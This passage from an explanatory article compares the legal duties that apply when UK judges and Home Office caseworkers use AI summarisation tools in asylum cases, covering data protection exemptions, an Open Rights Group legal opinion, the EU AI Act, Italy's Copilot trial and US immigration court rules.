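People can normally ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected. The Data Protection Act 2018 removes these rights where a judge or tribunal is acting in a judicial capacity. The man therefore cannot use data protection law to obtain Copilot's summary of his evidence or to have "March" changed back to "maybe March". The national data protection regulator has no power over this processing, but the judiciary has its own data protection panel for complaints.

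Despite the exemption, whoever controls the data must still keep it secure and have a lawful basis for using it, which is why an impact assessment made sense. Safeguards also apply to significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, but not to an appeal that a judge actually decides.

The Home Office has less protection. In 2026 the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote a legal opinion for Open Rights Group on the department's two AI tools for asylum cases. They conclude that the department is probably acting unlawfully by not telling asylum seekers about the tools, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*. They argue that fairness entitles asylum seekers to know how the department uses AI in their cases and to see the tools' summaries, particularly those of their own interviews,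 which they are well placed to correct.

They also argue that the department had to investigate the tools' accuracy, their risk of bias and the alternatives before using them on asylum claims. They warn that caseworkers who rely on bad summaries may overlook evidence or base decisions on material errors of fact. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* adds that the department has published no equality impact assessment for either tool.

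Only part of this reasoning carries over to judges.

| Duty | Home Office caseworker | Judge deciding an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Give people access to their data and correct it | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Answer to the data protection regulator | Yes | No |
| Consider the effect on equality under the public sector duty | Yes | No, for judicial functions |
| Investigate a tool before relying on it | Yes, according to the opinion | No clear equivalent |
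| Consider the important evidence and act fairly | Yes | Yes |

The opinion's argument about fairness is the one most useful to an appellant. An inaccurate summary can do the same damage whether a caseworker or a judge reads it, and the asylum seeker is equally well placed to correct it. But a judge normally hears from both sides before deciding, so the appellant has a chance to correct a misunderstanding that a caseworker might never mention. The case for disclosure is therefore weaker for judges than for caseworkers, but still serious when the judge never mentions the misunderstanding.

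The opinion is also legal advice for a campaign group, not a court ruling. Even if a judge accepted its argument, that would not by itself win an asylum appeal. Since Parliament narrowed the grounds of appeal in 2014, the First-tier Tribunal has had to decide whether removing the person would breach the UK's protection or human rights obligations. It does not allow an appeal merely because the Home Office acted unlawfully. The man could still use the opinion's arguments to ask for the Home Office's summary of his interview. If that summary dropped the "maybe", he could show the judge how the mistake got into the refusal letter.

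### Rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act, which does not apply in the UK, treats AI as high-risk when it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments, are not high-risk. Copilot's bundle summaries would be harder to classify because they help a judge interpret facts, but the Act exempts some preparatory tasks.

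High-risk status under EU law would bring duties that do not apply to British judges' use of Copilot, including assessing its effect on fundamental rights. But the EU has postponed these duties from mid-2026 to December 2027, according to the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation to which the UK belongs. EU courts do not have to meet them yet.

Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe would guarantee access to a human judge and make courts alone responsible for judicial power. The UK's position statement is consistent with both principles. The draft also calls for tools tailored to judicial work and deployed under public control. Copilot, an office assistant made by Microsoft, does not obviously fit that description.

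Italy is a closer comparison because its justice ministry tested Microsoft 365 Copilot. The ministry also obtained technical assurances from Microsoft. The body that governs Italy's judges considered the test results and updated its recommendations on AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence*.

American immigration courts have looser rules. Kocher's *AI Comes to Immigration Court* describes a 2025 memo by Sirce Owen, the acting head of the agency that runs them. Owen wrote that the agency neither bans generative AI in its proceedings nor requires anyone to disclose its use. She told judges to make sure their decisions do not rest on hallucinated cases or information, and warned lawyers that they could face discipline for submitting such material. The memo contains nothing like the British instruction to read the underlying documents.

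Kocher worries that American immigration judges, under pressure to clear about 3.5 million cases, could use AI to reject people faster and face few consequences for its mistakes, while immigration lawyers are punished for theirs. These judges are also less independent than British ones because they work for the Department of Justice.
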